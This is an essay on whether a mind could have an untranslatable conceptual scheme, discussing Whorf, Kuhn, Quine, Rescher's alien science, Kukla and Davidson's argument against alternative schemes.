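# Untranslatable conceptual schemes and whether any intelligence must be interpretable

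## What is a conceptual scheme, and what would make one untranslatable?

A conceptual scheme is the system of concepts with which a thinker or a community sorts and describes the world. Schemes differ between peoples and between periods of science, and philosophers disagree about how far the differences can go. Some hold that a mind could have an untranslatable scheme, one whose concepts we could never put into our own words. Others reply that calling something a mind already assumes that we could, in principle, interpret it, so the imagined case contradicts itself.

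Three philosophers have shaped the dispute. Nicholas Rescher argued that the science of an alien civilisation could be radically unlike ours. Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody can make sense of a scheme that resists all translation into our language. Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that we could not understand a lion even if it could talk. Their claims are not all about the same thing, so the key terms need to be clarified first.

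The American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf reported in *Science and Linguistics* (1940) that Hopi, a language of north-eastern Arizona, has one noun for everything that flies except birds, which have their own noun. The same word applies to an insect, an aeroplane and a pilot, and the context makes clear which one the speaker means. English has no such word, but it does have the phrase "flying thing other than a bird", and an English speaker could learn to use the Hopi noun from that description. A missing word is therefore far from enough to make a whole conceptual scheme untranslatable.

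### Scheme, translation, interpretation

Makeeva and Smirnov (2020), in *Концептуальные схемы и релятивизм* ("Conceptual Schemes and Relativism"), require a conceptual scheme to be a system of concepts that is expressed in some language and rich enough to support the thinking of a person or a community, so a single unusual noun does not qualify. They trace the idea to Immanuel Kant, who never used the term. Kant held that the mind imposes its own forms, such as space, time and the concept of cause, on raw sensation. He took these forms to be the same in every human being, so there could be only one scheme. Later German thinkers, among them Johann Gottfried Herder and Wilhelm von Humboldt, cared more about language and the differences between peoples, and they allowed that there might be several schemes.

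Davidson proposed that people who speak different languages share a conceptual scheme if one language can be translated into the other. A scheme is then a set of languages that can be translated into one another, so English and French speakers have the same one. Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, argues that this test depends on one particular notion of a scheme, which he traces to the American philosopher W. V. Quine, and that believers in alternative schemes would do better to drop it. In a later reply to Davidson, which Wang quotes, Quine wrote that instead of "a very alien conceptual scheme" he could as well have said "a language awkward or baffling to translate".

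Translation here means matching sentences of one language with sentences that say the same thing in another language as it now stands. Interpretation is broader and means working out what a speaker means and believes by any route, including learning the speaker's language without translating it. A child learning a first language interprets the people around her but doesn't translate, since she has no other language to translate into. Because interpretation is possible without translation, it matters a good deal whether an author who says "untranslatable" also means "uninterpretable".

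Davidson distinguishes total from partial failure of translation. Failure is total when no significant range of sentences in one language can be translated into the other, and partial when some range can be translated and some range cannot.

### Where the idea of different schemes comes from

Whorf concluded from his Hopi examples that grammar shapes a speaker's ideas, whereas common sense holds that it merely expresses them. From this he derived a "principle of relativity", according to which people with the same physical evidence will form different pictures of the world unless their languages are similar or can somehow be "calibrated" against each other. He thought scientists everywhere agree only because they speak related languages or have adopted the whole Western system.

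His main example was time. By his account, a Hopi verb has no past, present or future tense. It marks the kind of validity the speaker claims for the statement, which may be a report, an expectation or a general truth. Hopi speakers say "I left on the fifth day" rather than "I stayed five days". In *An American Indian Model of the Universe*, published after his death, Whorf (1950) went further and maintained that Hopi "contains no reference to time, either explicit or implicit". In place of space and time he found two broad categories. One covers everything that is or has been accessible to the senses, past and present alike. The other covers the future and everything mental, including the strivings that the Hopi find in animals, plants and things. The verb *tunatya* describes activity in this second category. Translators usually render it as "hope", but it also carries some of the meaning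 of "thought", "desire" and "cause", and the form that would be expected to mean "begins to hope" means "comes true".

This is a much better candidate for an alien concept than the noun for flying things, but the evidence does not fully support the conclusion. In 1940 Whorf himself wrote that Hopi speakers have a psychological kind of time and verb forms that show the order of events, which is hard to reconcile with "no reference to time". The linguist Ekkehart Malotki later devoted a book, *Hopi Time* (1983), to the language's temporal constructs. Whorf also explained *tunatya* in English. He admitted that his explanation was only approximate, but Davidson later emphasized that Whorf could give one at all.

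A second source is the history of science. Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian, and Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher, both claimed in 1962 that some successive scientific theories are "incommensurable", a term from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square have no common measure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn came to the idea as a graduate student in the 1940s, while struggling with passages of Aristotle's physics that looked like nonsense. He could not believe that Aristotle had written nonsense, and the passages made sense once he stopped reading "motion" as only change of place. Aristotle's word *kinesis* also covers growth, shrinkage, coming into being and decay, so movement through space is just a special case.

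Kuhn first used "incommensurable" for differences in concepts, in methods and in the problems that scientists think worth solving. Over the following decades he narrowed it to classification. Ptolemy counted the sun as a planet but not the earth, and Copernicus did the reverse. Kuhn's later account rests on what he called the no-overlap principle: within one theory, two kinds may not share members unless one kind includes the other, as "animal" includes "dog". A modern astronomer therefore cannot simply add Ptolemy's "planet" to her vocabulary, because the sun would then fall under two sets of laws and she would have conflicting expectations about it. "Planets orbit the sun" is true for Copernicus but incoherent in Ptolemy's terms, since the sun is one of his planets.

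Feyerabend's notion of incommensurability was purely logical. He called two theories incommensurable when their principles give shared words such different meanings that neither theory can be deduced from the other, and no prediction from one can formally contradict a prediction from the other. For example, an Aristotelian who says "The ball fell down" means that the ball's impetus pushed it towards its natural place. A Newtonian who says it means that gravity pulled the ball towards the earth's centre of mass. So if one predicts that the ball will fall and the other predicts that it will not, they only appear to contradict each other.

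Readers took Kuhn and Feyerabend to be saying that scientists cannot compare incommensurable theories and that the choice between them is irrational. Kuhn denied this repeatedly, and Feyerabend worked out how an experiment could still decide between such theories. Davidson glosses "incommensurable" as "not intertranslatable", which is close to Kuhn's own usage, though Kuhn came to apply the word to small clusters of terms that scientists define through one another rather than to whole languages.

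The third source is a thought experiment in Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studies a people whose language no outsider has ever learned, and he has no interpreter or dictionary. Quine called this job radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a local says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. He tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on various occasions and noting whether people agree. At first he does not know which sound means yes. If he keeps hearing "Evet" and "Yok", he can repeat people's own remarks back to them, and the answer he then gets most often is probably "yes". In time he can gather good evidence that the locals assent to "Gavagai?" in just the circumstances in which he would assent to "Rabbit?".

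So far this is ordinary empirical work. It becomes harder when the linguist moves from translating the whole utterance to translating the word. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, and there are undetached rabbit parts, so "gavagai" could be a term for any of them, or even a name for rabbithood. Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a stage of it and at some of its parts. The linguist has to ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?", and to do so he must first decide which local expression means "the same". If he takes a certain construction to mean "are the same", he will conclude from the answers that gavagais are rabbits, but if he takes it to mean "are stages of the same animal", he will conclude from the same answers that they are rabbit stages. Quine thought either choice would work, provided that the linguist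 made compensating adjustments elsewhere in his dictionary and grammar.

From this Quine drew the thesis of the indeterminacy of translation. Linguists could write rival manuals for translating one language into another that all fit everything speakers are disposed to say, yet give incompatible translations in countless places. Quine held that beyond a certain point there is no fact about which translation is right, so the problem is not just that the linguist can never be sure. Becoming bilingual does not remove it, since two bilinguals could speak both languages exactly alike and still translate between them in incompatible ways. Quine had no pair of rival manuals, and explained that building a second would mean redoing the whole work of translation. His thesis rests on how little of a language the observable evidence determines.

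Indeterminacy is nearly the opposite of untranslatability, because Quine's linguist has too many possible translations. But it also casts doubt on reports of alien minds. Quine observed that when a people's thinking seems inscrutable, the linguist may simply have translated badly, and when it seems remarkably like ours, he may have read his own habits into their speech. Quine suspected that most talk of languages carrying different outlooks on the world reflected this freedom in translation. He did allow some contrasts that do not depend on the choice of translation manual. Certain islanders are said to call pelicans their half-brothers. They have a short sentence to which they assent when they see either a half-brother or a pelican, and probably no equally short one for half-brothers alone. English speakers have a short sentence for half-brothers alone, but probably no equally short one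 that covers both.

### Four claims about a foreign language

People who call a language or a scheme untranslatable may have any of four things in mind.

1. The language has no ready counterparts for some of our words, or ours has none for some of its words.
2. Nobody can translate the language into ours, but a person can learn it.
3. No human being could learn it.
4. No human being could even recognise it as a language.

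Hardly anyone disputes claim 1. The Hopi noun for flying things and the islanders' word for half-brothers and pelicans both illustrate it, and Davidson grants that one language may have predicates that match none in another. We can say exactly where the mismatch lies because most of the rest of the language translates.

Claim 2 is Kuhn's considered view of old science. He once described the historian's work as a special sort of translation, but he withdrew that description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to think that historians learn Aristotle's language as they would any other, become bilingual, and take care to keep the two vocabularies apart. He thought that some of Aristotle's propositions about force and the void cannot be expressed in Newtonian terms, even enriched ones.

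The last clause of the definition matters because a language can grow. Quine asks who would translate "Neutrinos lack mass" into the language of his imagined people. Anyone who tried would coin words or stretch the meanings of old ones, and would justify this by saying that the locals lacked the concepts. Under this definition, the sentence becomes translatable only once the new words are in use. Kuhn's case is meant to be harder, because the no-overlap principle stops anyone from simply adding the missing words. His reply to Davidson depends on the difference between translating a language and learning it.

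Claim 3 shifts the subject from languages to the limits of human beings. Whorf described an imaginary people who can see only blue. They would have no word for blue, because they would never have seen a colour to contrast it with, and we would translate their words for shades of blue as "light" and "dark". A dictionary would not help them, since they would need to see another colour. According to claim 3, some possible language is beyond our understanding in roughly the way that ours is beyond theirs. Neither Hopi nor Aristotle's Greek can be evidence for this. Human children have learned every human language, and Whorf and Kuhn could describe their cases only because they had come to understand them.

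Claim 4 entails claim 3, because anyone who had learned a language would have recognised it as a language. Claim 3 does not entail claim 4, because people might see some creatures act on each other's signals and become convinced that they were exchanging messages, yet never learn to understand them. Davidson mentions a very short way to defend claim 4, which is to say that anything showing we could not interpret some activity in our language would also show that the activity was not speech. He believed this was true, but thought it should be the conclusion of an argument rather than an assumption.

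### Whether such a scheme could exist, and whether we could know

We can ask of each of the four claims whether it could be true and whether there is evidence for it. For claims 1 and 2, a good example answers both questions. If Kuhn is right about Aristotle, historians know of a language that people can learn but cannot translate into ours, so such a language is possible.

Claim 3 already weakens the connection. Suppose linguists worked on an alien language for three hundred years and made no progress. Their failure would be some evidence that no human could learn it, but we would also expect them to fail if the language were merely very hard.

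For claim 4, the two questions are completely separate. Nobody could produce an example, because presenting something as an unrecognisable language requires recognising it as a language. But the claim might still be true. Wang finds it perfectly imaginable that there are intelligent creatures whose conceptual framework is largely different from ours, and he says this thought does not impress Davidson because nobody could verify it. Someone who believes in such creatures has to argue from general considerations, such as how much any creature's concepts depend on its body, surroundings and interests. An opponent who thinks there are none, or that the suggestion is empty, needs a premise connecting "we could never tell" to that conclusion. Quine faced a similar objection when he supposed that two men might agree in everything they were disposed to say and still mean different things. He admitted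 that someone could call this "a distinction without a difference", and he responded by restating the point as one about translation manuals, which linguists can at least write down and compare.

A believer in alien schemes has no such manuals to offer, but can reject translatability as the test of a language. Wang credits Rescher with the reply that believers in alternative schemes never accepted this test, so it doesn't count against their view when a supposed language fails it.

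## Could alien science be radically unlike ours?

Rescher thought that the science of a distant civilisation would probably be so different from ours that we could make nothing of it without learning it from the beginning. Science is a hard test of whether concepts can differ radically, because scientists everywhere study the same nature and might be expected to arrive at the same ideas, whereas customs and religions can vary freely. If concepts can diverge radically even in science, they can presumably diverge anywhere.

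Rescher published the argument in 1984 as *Extraterrestrial Science*, which appeared the next year in a collection on alien intelligence. He restated it in *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science* (1987) and set out a late version at length in *The Realm of Facts* (2020). That version starts from the popular idea that some alien civilisation must be scientifically ahead of us. Rescher thought this very unlikely, because one party can be ahead of another only if both are doing the same sort of thing. It makes no sense, for example, to call Chinese cookery more or less advanced than Roman.

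### Judging a science by its aims

Rescher points out that "science" is our word, so whether aliens have a science depends on whether we would apply the word to what they do, "once we came to understand them". He would apply it if they are trying to explain, predict and control nature, whatever they end up believing. Our own history counts against requiring them to believe roughly what our scientists believe. The Greek thinkers before Socrates began our scientific tradition, but their views look almost nothing like modern physics, and Newton's physics does not look much like it either.

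Rescher's argument needs this functional test, because a test based on content would rule out a radically different science by definition. By holding the aims of science fixed, he can ask how much everything else might vary. He thinks it could vary almost without limit, including the mathematics aliens use to formulate their theories, the topics that interest them, and their concepts.

### Mathematics, topics and concepts

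Rescher imagines an alien arithmetic that compares quantities without counting them. Its users could tell that one shoal of fish was larger than another but would have no number for either. He also imagines jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea with few solid objects to measure. Their geometry might be mostly topological, dealing with features that survive stretching and bending, such as whether a loop is closed, rather than with size and shape. In a talk at the University of Pittsburgh, he also wondered whether beings without digits would think digitally, and he credited the psychologist William James with an earlier speculation about the science of lobsters and bees (University of Pittsburgh, 2012).

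In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, from the same collection, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky (1985) argued that aliens are less likely to differ from us in arithmetic than in anything else. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had examined the first few thousand of the simplest Turing machines, which are abstract computers that each follow a short list of rules. Some machines stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly lengthened a string of symbols by one, which is the beginning of counting. Minsky concluded that any process resembling arithmetic either is arithmetic or is vastly more complicated.

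Minsky also invited readers to try building a number system that leaves out 4. Two and two must then make something else, say 5, so 5 becomes an even number, and so do 7 and 9. Making the rest of the system consistent only gives the old numbers new names. Since evolution and learning both start with simple things, Minsky expected aliens to discover counting early and to count exactly as we do.

Minsky called his own arguments very weak, and the experiment covered only tiny machines. The experiment still counts against the idea of a mature alien science without numbers, because such a science would have missed one of the simplest useful ideas. Numbers might still matter less to aliens than to us, so the jellyfish could have a mainly topological science. But human mathematicians study topology too, and they could probably understand that science quite well.

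Alien science could also cover different topics from ours. Rescher thinks scientific research tends to follow practical interests. A society of porpoises might have no crystallography but a very sophisticated hydrodynamics, and mole-like creatures might never dream of optics. Aliens whose surroundings contained no lodestones or electrical storms might never have reason to think about electromagnetism. He explains our own astronomy the same way. We can see the sky because we live on the surface of our planet and have eyes, and the seasonal positions of the stars matter to us because we depend on farming.

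This is plausible, but it has little to do with translation. A porpoise that has never thought about crystals is like a person who has never studied them, and human engineers who work on the flow of water would have much to discuss with the porpoises. The philosopher Colin McGinn takes a milder view in *Earth Philosophy* that fits such cases better. He thinks scientists on a wholly liquid or gaseous planet might have a science that overlapped with ours but was not identical to it.

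Rescher thinks the most significant differences between schemes are differences in concepts, where one scheme includes something entirely absent from the other. Galen, a Greek physician of the second century, explained illness by an imbalance among four bodily fluids, the humours. Louis Pasteur, a French chemist of the nineteenth century, explained it by microbes. In Rescher's view these theories are about different things, so they do not give rival answers to one question. Galen had no opinion about bacteria. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, he also used this example against Davidson.

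He then imagines aliens whose bodies are loose aggregates of units, grouped into wholes that can overlap. Such creatures might find social concepts so important that they came to describe all of nature in social terms. We would find their descriptions very hard to grasp, because they would rest on a kind of shared experience we have never had.

Galen and Pasteur are a good example of two schemes with different subject matter. But as evidence for an untranslatable scheme, they have the same weakness as Whorf's Hopi verbs, since the humours and microbes can each be introduced in one English sentence. Rescher's loose aggregates would be a much better example, but he made them up, and he gives no sample of what their social physics would contain, suggesting only that we would find it hard.

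### Learning a science that nobody can explain to us

Rescher's stronger argument compares alien science with our own future science. We cannot predict the answers scientists will reach centuries from now, or even their questions, since those will arise from answers that nobody has yet. *What Science Cannot Know*, a First Things article on another of his books, gives his example of the ancient Romans, who could not predict the effects of electronic computers because they had never thought of such machines. Rescher suggests that we are in roughly the same position with a distant alien science, because our present concepts give us no access to it.

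The comparison works well against the assumption that alien science must be a larger collection of the things we already know. But it also limits how strange the aliens can be, because people will have learned our future science by the time it exists. Nobody in Newton's day could have framed the questions of quantum mechanics, but the subject was within human ability, since universities now teach it to undergraduates in a year or two. To show that alien science might be beyond us altogether, Rescher would have to rely on a difference between alien science and our future science. The obvious one is that humans will reach our future science by small steps that other humans can follow, while no such series of steps leads from our science to the aliens'.

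Rescher does not press this difference. He writes that alien science would strike us as gibberish until we had learned it "from the ground up", and that the aliens might "just barely" be able to teach it to us, though they almost certainly could not explain it. Explaining a theory to someone means stating it in terms she already has, whereas teaching it means training her until she has the terms she needs. Rescher's aliens would therefore have a science that we could not translate but might still come to understand, which is also how Kuhn came to think of Aristotle. Elsewhere Rescher wonders whether we could come to understand such a science at all, but he offers no argument for this more pessimistic view.

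### One world, one science

Rescher's opponents reason that aliens live in the same universe as we do and must therefore have found much the same science. The physicist Edward Purcell, discussing what we could talk about with distant correspondents, wrote that we have "mathematics in common, and physics, and astronomy". Carl Sagan, the astronomer who popularised the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, said much the same. Rescher named this the one-world, one-science argument. In full it has three steps:

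1. The laws of nature are the same everywhere.
2. So any advanced science will share at least some of its content with ours.
3. That shared content will give the two civilisations something to talk about.

Rescher accepts the first step but denies that the second follows. He says a science results from an interaction between nature and the beings who investigate it. He compares it to a chemical reaction in which nature supplies only one of the ingredients, and we cannot separate the contributions afterwards. Some early peoples thought the sun was a god, others thought it was a great mass of fire, and we think it is a thermonuclear reactor. A botanist, a painter and a woodcarver see different things in the same piece of driftwood. Anyone who investigates exactly the same question will get the same answer, but a science develops according to which questions its practitioners ask and in what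 order, and aliens would ask different ones.

Rescher also considers a version of the argument that appeals to shared problems. On this version, common problems force common solutions, and the aliens share our problem of coming to terms with the world. Natural science is our solution, so it is probably theirs too. Rescher denies that the problem is shared. The aliens live in a different environment and have different senses and resources, so they need to work out different things. Anyone who says that they face our problem assumes that they stand to nature as we do, which is the point in dispute.

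These replies show that one world does not guarantee one science. But I think the examples support much less than Rescher's conclusion that different civilisations would have "little if any actual overlap in conceptual content". The botanist and the woodcarver can explain to each other what they see in the driftwood. The people who thought the sun was a fire were mistaken, and later astronomers corrected them, so that example fits gradual convergence between inquirers at least as well as divergence.

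Rescher's answer about problems has a limit too. Minsky grants that aliens will have had a different history, but he argues that every problem-solver has to work with limited space, time and materials. He thinks any intelligence will need ways to represent objects, causes and goals to manage these limits. Creatures in a methane sea do not need to find drinking water, but they still have to decide what to do next with the time they have. Rescher gives no reason to think that only the problems we don't share with aliens affect their concepts.

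### An estimate of how many civilisations share our science

Rescher puts rough figures on his argument by multiplying the number of star systems in the observable universe by the chance of passing each stage on the way to a science like ours.

| Stage | Chance of passing | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Star systems in the observable universe | | 10²² |
| A suitable planet, neither too hot nor too cold, with the right chemistry for life | 1 in 100 | 10²⁰ |
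| Life arises, develops complex nervous systems, and becomes intelligent and sociable | 1 in a million | 10¹⁴ |
| Intelligent beings develop technology, complex societies, institutions of learning and theoretical science | 1 in 10 million | 10⁷ |
| Their science guides their technology, in roughly the direction ours has taken | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The ten million civilisations in the fourth row have a science in the functional sense. The one civilisation in the last row has a science we could meaningfully compare with ours, and since we already exist, that civilisation may well be us.

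Rescher warns that nobody should give the particular numbers much credence, and that by the time he reaches sociology he is on "very thin ice". He still thinks their general tendency is informative, but it isn't, at least for the question of concepts. The final factor combines a one-in-a-thousand chance that a civilisation lets its science guide its technology with a one-in-ten-thousand chance that this technology points in a direction like ours. He supports the second figure by recalling how diverse sciences could be, so the estimate assumes the diversity that his argument needed to establish. If we change this figure to one in ten, a thousand civilisations have a science comparable with ours, and nothing in the calculation favours his figure over that one.

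The one-in-a-thousand figure is also in tension with the functional test. Under that test, control over nature is one of the three aims that make an activity scientific, yet Rescher supposes that only one scientific civilisation in a thousand ever uses its science to achieve such control.

### Kukla's selection problem

The philosopher André Kukla attacks the argument in *The One World, One Science Argument* (2008). He is willing to grant that the laws of nature are the same everywhere and even that the aliens, whom he calls Aldebaranians, have concepts similar to ours, which should make his attack harder for the argument's defenders to dispute. A blog post, *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016), explains his reasoning step by step before criticising it.

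Kukla starts from the fact that neither civilisation knows all the scientific truths. We know some, the Aldebaranians know some, and the two collections might have nothing in common. He calls this the selection problem. Let X be the hypothesis that there is no overlap between the two sciences, and let OS ("one science") be the claim that there is some. X and OS cannot both be true, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1:

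p(X) + p(OS) ≤ 1

If we could show that X was improbable, we could be confident of OS. But Kukla thinks we have no good reason to call X either likely or unlikely. If he is right, we cannot assign a high probability to OS, since that would commit us to a low one for X. We should therefore suspend judgement on the one-world, one-science argument until new evidence turns up.

Defenders might argue that X is improbable, and Kukla considers four arguments for this. The first is that there are only a few fundamental laws, so two advanced sciences would be bound to have found the same ones. Kukla replies that there may be a huge number of fundamental laws, or none at all, only endless deeper layers, and that neither side need have reached them. The second is that any civilisation we talk to must know how to build a radio transmitter. Kukla answers that organisms could evolve to emit radio signals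 without understanding anything, and that the aliens need not use radio. The third is that evolution gives all intelligent species some of the same true beliefs, because they face similar conditions. Kukla doubts this, and here the blogger agrees that the argument fails, since even a lion and a capybara, on a single planet, face quite different challenges.

Kukla thinks the selection problem arises again in mathematics, because the aliens might know one part of it and we another. The blogger finds this hard to believe. Human beings have learned to handle a great variety of formal systems, some of them inconsistent, and it would be strange if aliens had a mathematics that we could not understand at all. Minsky's experiment also gives reason for doubt. Kukla's argument works best if each civilisation selects independently from a vast number of mathematical truths. If some ideas are much simpler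 than the rest, everyone who searches will come to them first, and the selections will not be independent.

Kukla also argues that the selection problem can never be solved, because all we know about the Aldebaranians is that they are intelligent, and humans were intelligent long before they had any science. As the blogger replies, this changes the subject. Purcell and Sagan were talking about aliens who exchange messages between the stars, which takes more than intelligence.

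Kukla and Rescher often agree, but Kukla's agnosticism is a problem for both Rescher and his opponents. If we have no idea how likely two sciences are to overlap at all, we cannot say that they almost certainly do or, with Rescher, that they almost certainly don't. Rescher answers that a creature's body, surroundings and interests influence what it investigates. This makes complete overlap very improbable, but it is much weaker evidence that there is no overlap at all.

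Kukla's other objection is that the one-world, one-science argument is superfluous. Its defenders looked for common ground because they assumed that communication required it. But babies learn a language in a few years, without special effort, from people with whom they have never discussed anything. If that is right, Rescher could be correct about the diversity of sciences and we might still learn to talk with aliens. The blogger objects that babies have a great deal in common with their parents, including the same kind of body, a home, and perhaps an inborn capacity for human language. The objection seems right to me. Babies can learn a language without already knowing one, but no baby has learned a language from a creature of a different species with a different kind of body, so we can't infer from their example how much similarity the learning requires.

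### How far success narrows a science

The most serious difficulty for Rescher is that a theory's success depends partly on nature. Spacecraft land safely on other planets, satellite navigation depends on corrections from Einstein's theory, and some quantum predictions match measurements to a dozen decimal places. Planetary Radio (2025) presented this familiar evidence before questioning it. It would be surprising if theories this successful captured nothing about how the world is.

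*Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* argues that alien science should agree with ours about something. Physicists apply modern physics at every scale, from the very small to the very large, so our physics covers objects of whatever size the aliens study. And a science that predicts accurately and supports technology must match the structure of the world in some respects. Rescher would have trouble rejecting this second premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he measures scientific progress by success in application, especially in prediction and control, and he maintains that a theory of subatomic matter could not help us explain real atomic explosions unless it was about something real.

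But agreement about predictions is compatible with quite different concepts, at least over a limited range. Ptolemy and Copernicus predicted the positions of the planets about equally well, although they disagreed about which bodies were planets. The room for such differences shrinks as predictions become more precise and cover more of nature, because fewer theories pass all the tests. Nobody knows how small it becomes. Physicist Daniel Whiteson, in *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, thinks that if alien physics turned out to be different, our own theories would be less objective and universal than we often believe. Rescher drew a milder conclusion, that human science does describe reality, but as it appears to creatures with our capacities and interests.

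Predictive success can also make it easier to translate between two schemes, because it gives an interpreter somewhere to start. Suppose alien astronomers and ours both predict an eclipse for the same day. We could look for the part of their message that carries the date, then work back to the calculations that produced it. Similarly, human physicists can formulate the same mechanics in terms of forces or energy, and they can derive one version from the other because both yield the same predictions.

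A defender of radical difference could say that aliens might have powerful technology and no theory behind it. Whiteson (2026) raises this possibility in *Do aliens do physics?*. Literary Hub's *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?* grants that science might not be strictly necessary for advanced technology, but considers such technology more likely in a species that understands physical laws. Rescher observes that bees do things we cannot do, yet nobody takes them for scientists. All of this may be true, but it doesn't help the defender, because creatures that built starships by blind trial and error would have no theory for us to misunderstand.

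### Whether we could recognise the aims without the beliefs

The functional test was meant to let us identify a science without assuming that its doctrines resemble ours, but to apply it we have to find out what the aliens are trying to do. Suppose that some creatures on a distant planet always move underground an hour before their star flares. They might be astronomers, or animals with an inherited reflex. Rescher himself says that splendid predictions do not prove that anyone has a science, because they might come from some natural attunement, and that technical wonders count only if they result from theoretical knowledge. So before we can credit the creatures with a science, we need evidence that they have reasons for their predictions, and some idea of what those reasons are.

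Explanation is even harder to detect from outside. We can see a prediction come true, but we cannot tell that a string of signals explains a flare unless we understand at least some of the signals. So we could not establish that aliens had a science, in Rescher's sense, while finding their thought wholly uninterpretable. Similarly, Minsky thinks it makes no sense to call the behaviour of a storm or a stone intelligent if we cannot say how it resembles ours.

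Whether this refutes the possibility of an uninterpretable science depends on how we read Rescher's test, which is whether we would call the aliens' activity scientific once we understood it. Read literally, the test assumes that we could come to understand the activity. One that no human could ever understand would either fail to be a science or fall outside the test, so Rescher would have agreed with Davidson about the extreme case before starting to argue. On a looser reading, aliens have a science if they have the three aims, whether or not anyone could ever find out. That leaves room for a science that no human could recognize, but it requires an account of what makes it true that a creature has such aims, apart from the sort of evidence an interpreter would use. Rescher does not give one.

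Rescher also restricts the possibilities when he estimates how many species become intelligent. He remarks that it is difficult to see how anything deserving the name of science could exist without conceptions of space, time, process, unit, function and order. On this view, any aliens who have a science share a set of very general concepts with us, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that there would be little or no conceptual overlap. Requiring a conception of unit is especially hard to reconcile with the creatures who compare but never count.

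Of the four claims in the previous section, Rescher gives good support to claim 1, that a foreign language and ours may each lack counterparts for the other's words. He also makes claim 2 plausible. Aliens could well have a science that nobody could state in any current human language, but that a patient person could learn. For claim 3, that no human being could learn it, he only suggests that their experience might be too different from ours. He gives no support to claim 4, that we could not even recognise it as a language, and on the literal reading his own test rules out such a science.

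## Why did Davidson deny that a wholly untranslatable language makes sense?

Read literally, Rescher's test guarantees that we could come to understand any alien science, but only because of how he uses the word "science". Davidson wanted a similar guarantee for every language, but one based on an argument. He gave the argument in his December 1973 presidential address to the Eastern Division of the American Philosophical Association, which published it the following year.

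Davidson was arguing against conceptual relativism, the view that there are several conceptual schemes and that what is real depends on which one you have. He pointed out that its advocates keep explaining supposedly alien schemes in their own language. Whorf gave the contents of Hopi sentences in English, and Kuhn described the world before a scientific revolution in the vocabulary of the scientists who came after it. Relativists also often describe schemes as points of view. But we can make sense of two points of view only if we can place both on one map, and if we can do that, we can compare them.

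These remarks tell against people who offer examples. Someone who argues on general grounds that untranslatable schemes are possible, without claiming to describe one, contradicts nothing. So Davidson needed an argument that would apply even to a language that nobody could illustrate. It goes roughly like this:

1. Two communities have different conceptual schemes only if nobody can translate the language of one into the language of the other.
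2. So a scheme wholly different from ours would be a language of which we could translate no significant part.
3. To make sense of this, we need to say what makes an activity a language without mentioning translation.
4. Believers in alternative schemes say that a language organises, or fits, something outside all languages, such as the world or experience.
5. A language that organised the world or experience would have to deal with many of the things that our language deals with, so we could translate some of it.
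6. To say that a language fits the world or experience is only to say that it is largely true.
7. So a wholly different scheme would be a language that is largely true but that we cannot translate.
8. We have no understanding of truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation.
9. So we cannot make sense of a wholly different scheme.

### Schemes and languages

Davidson ties schemes to languages because he finds the alternatives worse. If the two were separate, a mind with its own categories could use a language with a different structure, and we would have to ask which took precedence. He also rejects the idea that the mind grasps reality without categories and language then distorts it, because a mind without categories or concepts would lack the traits that make it a mind. Finally, he denies that anyone could set aside their language, keep thinking, and compare schemes from a neutral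 position.

*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) uses Davidson's own work to find counterexamples to his inference from "no untranslatable languages" to "no alternative schemes", and attributes the inference to an equivocation. Wang objects to identifying schemes with languages at all. He argues that a scheme shapes what people believe, so it cannot itself be a language or a set of sentences they accept.

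If Wang is right, people who translate each other without difficulty might still differ in something worth calling a scheme. That matters a great deal to whether there are alternative schemes of any kind, but less to whether a mind could have concepts that we could never put into words. If such a mind had a language that expressed its concepts, we could not translate that language, whatever we decided to call a scheme. The argument would not apply to creatures that think without speaking, but Davidson held that a person could not lose language and keep the ability to think.

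### The short argument

Davidson mentions, but sets aside, a short argument that an activity we cannot interpret is not speech. Suppose explorers find creatures on another planet that click at each other. If the explorers discover that a certain click means danger, they have a reason to regard the clicking as speech, but they have also begun to translate it. It is unclear what reason they could have to regard it as speech without discovering what any click means.

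Davidson calls the argument unsatisfactory because it does little more than make translatability into a familiar language part of the definition of "language", and an opponent can reject that definition. The argument also leaves a gap between what the explorers could find out and what the creatures are doing, which he does not mention.

Davidson supports this conclusion with the connection between speech and belief. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must intentionally present herself as believing it, so a speaker needs many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions. Davidson thinks it unlikely that we could intelligibly attribute such complex attitudes to someone whose words we could not translate. We can tell from a dog's behaviour that it expects its dinner, but it is hard to imagine what a dog could do that would show a belief about perseverance and honour.

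This gives us good reason to think that if we couldn't translate the creatures' clicks, we couldn't say what they believed. But we could still be right to think they believed something. A traveller who overhears two strangers quarrelling in a language she doesn't know can be sure that they disagree without knowing what about. Davidson could reply that she is relying on long experience of other people, and that somebody could translate the quarrel for her. Both points are true, but they make the connection between belief and translation looser than his argument requires. Davidson admits that until we can say more about the connection, the case against untranslatable languages "remains obscure".

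### Saturnian and Plutonian

Davidson then considers an objection to using translation as the test of a language. We might be able to translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian into Saturnian, although nobody could translate Plutonian into English. In a long series of languages, each might be close enough to its neighbour for acceptable translation, but the differences could add up until we could not translate the last language at all. Its speakers would have a system of concepts entirely alien to us.

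Davidson answers by asking how we would know that a Saturnian was translating Plutonian. We might take her to be telling us so, but then we would wonder whether we had translated her correctly.

This argument is less decisive than it sounds. Suppose we had talked and traded with Saturnians for decades without any trouble over their word for "translate". Her remark would then be as good as any other testimony from a reliable source. If we doubted it only because it implied that an untranslatable language exists, we would be assuming that no such language could exist.

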